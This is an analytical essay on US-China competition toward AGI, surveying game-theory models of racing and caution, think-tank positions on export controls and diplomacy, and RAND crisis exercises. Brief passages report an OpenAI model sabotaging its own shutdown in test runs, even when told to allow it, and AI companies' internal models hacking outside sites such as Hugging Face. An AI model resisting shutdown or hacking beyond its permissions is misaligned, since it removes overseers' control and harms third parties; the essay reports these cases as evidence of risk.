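When c is 10, a country with a cautious rival can get 66 instead of 60 by racing. Both countries therefore race and end up with 50. When c is 25, racing alone yields only 51, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual caution.

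Holding back is still risky, because a country that does so while its rival races gets 19 instead of 35. Abraham and colleagues emphasize that cooperation requires verification, and their payoffs can be used to calculate how much confidence it must provide. When c is 25, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 64 percent likely to do the same. The threshold in this example is 16 divided by c, so it falls to 16 percent when c is 100. The greater the danger both countries see, the less reliable their inspections need to be.

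However, both countries have to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume they hold identical beliefs. If Washington thought c was 25 but Beijing thought it was 10, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington's best reply would be to race as well.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, however large c is. Both countries bear all of c as soon as one of them races, so a country with a racing rival gets 60 − c if it races too and 44 − c if it holds back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the expected harm from a disaster doesn't affect the threshold for deploying AGI. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a first strike becomes less attractive as the expected war becomes more destructive.

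But a second reckless AGI program would probably add to the danger. If it lowers each country's payoff by a further amount, d, then racing against a racer yields 60 − c − d, while caution still yields 44 − c. Caution becomes the best reply when d exceeds 16. Abraham and colleagues mention that a second racer might add risk, but they do not work out this case.

The extra cost does not always lead both countries to hold back. If c is 10 and d is 20, each country does better by racing when the other holds back and by holding back when the other races, as in a game of chicken. If c is 25 and d is 20, each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

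The model also subtracts the full c from both countries' payoffs when the cautious country wins, even though that country's AGI should be safer. If it subtracted c only when a racing country won, and a second racer added no further loss, caution would be the best reply to racing once c passed about 53.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) also finds conditions in which a country should pause even if its rival races. It models a race to superintelligence in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Even so, the paper says that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, and it finds that the temptation to race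 is strongest when the two countries are nearly level.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that one country is certain to reach AGI. In their model, caution means getting there more safely, so the model cannot show whether a permanent ban would last.

They also consider a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. This makes cooperation easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the example with c at 10, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable when it earns each country at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, mutual caution has to earn at least 6 more. Either condition may be hard to meet when companies make money by releasing new models quickly.

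If the countries can change their choices between rounds, each can threaten to race permanently if the other races. This threat can sustain mutual caution even if a country would gain more in the short run by racing alone, provided that AGI is distant enough and both countries do better when both are cautious than when both race. But a country can punish only the racing it detects, so this solution also depends on verification.

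A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models competition between the United States and China. In a single round, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once he adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. This cooperation would support nonproliferation, which could restrict other countries and groups more than it restricted the United States or China.

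## Which analysts favor managed competition, and which favor restraint?

Whether two countries can both hold back depends on how much the winner of a race to AGI would gain and how dangerous the race would be. Nobody has measured either, so analysts rely on judgment, and they disagree within institutions as well as between them. Most want the United States to keep talking to China. They disagree about whether it should also tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, whether it should accept limits on its own AI, and whether it should offer China chips in return for safety commitments.

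### Against any agreement

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject arms control outright. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants limits on AI because it plans to cheat. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would let its own members ignore it. China is also behind in AI models and hardware, they say, so a slowdown for everyone else would help it catch up. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and to move "as quickly as possible."

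Some analysts consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a good argument against banning a particular use of AI, but a weaker one against limiting very large training runs, because inspectors could measure power use without knowing what a model will later do.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite chip smuggling and cloud rentals as signs that a treaty would be hard to enforce, although both also undermine the export controls they prefer. They think stricter policing could fix the controls and preserve Western leverage for up to a decade. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains these claims.

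They take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. They describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. But keeping chips from China does not stop an American model from resisting shutdown, and developing AI faster leaves less time to fix the problem.

### Slowing down together

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside sites. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "pace" the most advanced AI development, though they did not say how. The think tank's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on American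 officials to raise pacing with Beijing that September.

The proposal had five parts: an emergency channel for AI safety concerns, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat," a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents. The September summit produced a version of the emergency channel, for communicating about AI incidents.

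Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side in the talks, had already dismissed a pause on September 8. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replied that an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably considers a rushed American model the most likely source of such a threat.

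This explains why Beijing might want American companies to slow down, but not why it would slow its own, which, on the same account, it believes it has under control. Bessent's objection therefore still has some merit. Law professor Peter Salib's answer would be to pressure Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal.

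Helen Toner, now CSET's executive director, emphasizes persuasion. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it is observing and how it is responding. Her example is one of the July incidents, an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She calls it the "most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. Her remark takes no position on export controls or a slowdown. But such evidence could matter a great deal, because RAND's game-theory work suggests that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate around a shared understanding of the risks.

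### Talking without slowing down

Most of the CNAS and RAND analysts want something in between. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS argued for talks on military AI in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They consider military AI the easiest AI issue for the two countries to make progress on, because both want to avoid an accidental war, whereas their companies compete for the same customers and their governments distrust each other on surveillance and disease. They suggest that experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that officials discuss cases such as an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

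Skeptics say any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, which has a poor record of keeping promises such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler answer that American diplomats can promote responsible behavior without constraining American capabilities. Their position makes talks easier to defend in Washington but limits what China can expect to get from them. An earlier proposal by Stokes and Scharre (2025) was more ambitious about checking promises, suggesting that Trump and Xi have their governments work out the details of "implementation and verification."

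Stokes's later CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), includes both diplomacy and plans for confrontation in managed competition. He recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss the possible arrival of AGI. He also wants officials to rehearse situations in which Washington might act to keep China from building AGI, and to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" the technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks policymakers have to live with the tension between these policies because they cannot resolve it. However, a government that expects theft or sabotage has good reason to hide its progress, which would make it harder for Washington to track how close each country is to AGI, as Stokes also recommends.

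At RAND, Michael Chase and William Marcellino argue that AGI could raise the risk of conflict but also give both countries reasons to cooperate. Their paper, summarized in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), calls for diplomacy to begin right away because cooperation will not emerge by itself.

What should the two sides talk about? The January 2025 commentary RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends mostly nontechnical subjects, such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. China has practical experience to offer here, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. The commentary warns that technical safety research can also make AI more capable:

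- The method that trains a chatbot to be polite can equally train it to follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can hack could help train it to do so.
- Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

The Center for American Progress disagrees and wants both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that the United States would benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese models might become safer. The RAND commentary concedes that Chinese researchers will probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a short lead is worth.

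MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, support US-China talks on technical safety but not negotiations over it. In these talks, American and Chinese experts would compare their methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Carnegie Endowment analyst Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safety measures conditional on the other's.

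Parallel action needs no verification because neither country relies on the other's promise. It suits measures that help a country whatever its rival does, such as testing a model before a power company uses it, but it cannot produce a slowdown that each country would accept only if the other slowed down too.

### The dispute over chips

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith unless Washington pairs a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. But he would also accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities," according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They would not negotiate any such constraints, although they want to relax the chip controls.

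In *America Must Expand AI Export Controls Amid Talks with China*, Michelle Nie and Remler of CNAS also call for more controls while the talks continue. They would lengthen the American lead by closing three gaps, starting with remote access, the use of advanced chips over the internet by Chinese companies. The Commerce Department has since issued a rule restricting remote access, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The rule came out on November 16, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, which is some evidence that Washington can tighten controls and keep talking.

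Nie and her colleague Janet Egan would also restrict chipmaking equipment. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes their argument that withholding these tools limits China's chip production for years, beyond the immediate effect of chip controls on what it can buy. Egan and James Sanders objected to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, arguing that computing power is one of America's main advantages in AI.

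Mark MacCarthy calls export controls "a policy of the past." MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips and that the controls only speed its push for self-sufficiency. A CNAS (2025) op-ed in The Wall Street Journal draws the opposite conclusion from China's push for self-sufficiency. It argues that Xi was trying to replace Nvidia long before Washington imposed any restrictions, so selling more chips will not keep China dependent.

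If Beijing will build its own chips whatever Washington does, the controls can only delay it. MacCarthy accepts that Chinese chips will lag behind Nvidia's for a while. The controls are worth much more if the country that leads during those years gains a lasting advantage than if its rival can catch up later.

Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, who have both worked as CSET analysts, consider influence abroad as well as security. Their 2026 RAND paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, calls for the United States to "recalibrate" export controls and give more support to open models, which anyone can download, so that other countries do not come to rely on Chinese ones.

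Few analysts support trading chips directly for safety. MacCarthy and Schonander reject the idea, and McGuire wants export controls kept out of the safety talks. The Trump administration has already made a different trade, allowing the H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as divided between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and predicts an outcome between the two.

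Frelinger and Mueller (2026) avoid most of these choices in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can get through the transition to AGI safely whoever is ahead. They do not propose winning the race or slowing it.

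The table shows where these authors stand. A blank cell means that the author has not answered the question in the work listed.

| Author | Work and date | Tighten export controls? | Talk with China? | Limit US AI? | Trade chips for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, July 2026 | Yes | Not about arms control | No | No |
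| Nie and Remler | *America Must Expand AI Export Controls Amid Talks with China*, 2026 | Yes | | | |
| Stokes | *Superpowers and AGI*, August 2026 | Keep US technology from aiding China | Yes | | |
| Stokes and Remler | *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, May 2026 | | Yes, on military AI | Not its capabilities | |
| McGuire | *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, 2026 | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Modestly | No |
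| RAND | Commentary on AI security, January 2025 | | Yes, mostly nontechnical | | |
| Chase and Marcellino | Paper on AGI and cooperation, August 2025 | | Yes | | |
| Frelinger and Mueller | *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, April 2026 | | | No | |
| Daniels and Dohmen | *Open Models, Soft Power*, March 2026 | Recalibrate | | | |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Brookings commentary, July 2026 | No | Yes, technical | Not by negotiation | No |
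| Center for American Progress | *Pacing the Frontier*, September 2026 | | Yes | Explore pacing | |
| Salib | *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, October 2026 | | Yes | Yes, if mutual | Use throttling as leverage |

### How much is it worth to be first?

RAND has observed this debate in a series of crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots," in which participants discussed a crisis with a simulated national security adviser and recommended a response for the president. They first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

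Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI at the risk of destabilizing relations with China. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an "entente" with Beijing. These two beliefs correspond to the two quantities in RAND's game-theory model, the value of winning and the harm from racing. But the exercise cannot show that the beliefs caused the recommendations, because people who already wanted to confront China may have been more inclined to believe in a large first-mover advantage.

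RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to examine when an early lead in AGI would last. The lead fades in simulations where rivals copy the technology or the leader cannot invest fast enough to exploit it. Even a small lead compounds in those where using AI generates data that improves it, or where profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot match. Neither kind of feedback requires self-improving AI.

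Small differences in these forces have large effects. Suppose the leader starts with a 5 percent lead (an invented figure, like the others here). If rivals halve that lead each year, it falls below 1 percent in three years. If it instead grows by 40 percent a year, it passes 140 percent in ten years.

The simulations do not establish which of these futures is more likely, but they suggest that a follower does much better by acting while the gap is small. That could make a race more dangerous, because a country that fears falling behind for good has a reason to act before it knows whether its rival's lead will last.

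So far, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind. Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines* that in February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released a model that scored just below leading American models on popular coding tests. He attributes part of China's progress to "adversarial distillation," or training a model on the outputs of a better one. This copying helps shorten leads, and CNAS analysts want Washington to stop it. If Washington succeeds, a future American lead may last longer than past ones have.

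Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically give a country power. The country would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might lose control of it. There might not even be a recognizable moment when AGI arrives. But an advantage that takes years to build can still be very large, so his argument is better evidence against panic than against a first-mover advantage. His proposal to steal AGI technology assumes that a country could recover from coming second, though the setback would be serious. A RAND paper (2026) treats the race to develop AGI as only one of five national AI competitions, alongside others such as military use and adoption across the economy. It argues that AI's value to a country depends on the benefits left after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse.

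Frelinger and Mueller would try to reduce the first-mover advantage. In the earlier game-theory example, where the winner received 100 and the loser 20, racing was the better choice whenever its harm was below 16. If better defenses raised the loser's payoff to 60, the threshold would fall to 8, and a harm of 10 would be enough to make mutual caution stable. Both countries would need to see their potential gains shrink, though. American defenses might also shrink China's gains somewhat, by reducing what China could do with a lead.

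Remler argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can already do, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. On this view, neither a comfortable American lead nor a slowdown that left existing models in use would make the United States safe.

### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, supported *Red Lines*. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work and publishes a list of its donors each year. RAND paid for its study of decisive economic advantage with income from its operations and gifts from supporters. It says its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, and that its research reports go through peer review.

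*Red Lines* fits poorly with the suspicion that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, pays for arguments for restraint. Remler complains that Western researchers have inflated the risks of American AI while giving Chinese developers "a free pass," and he asks for more scrutiny of Chinese models, not a slowdown at home. A funder can still influence research without changing its conclusions, by deciding which questions analysts have the time and money to study.
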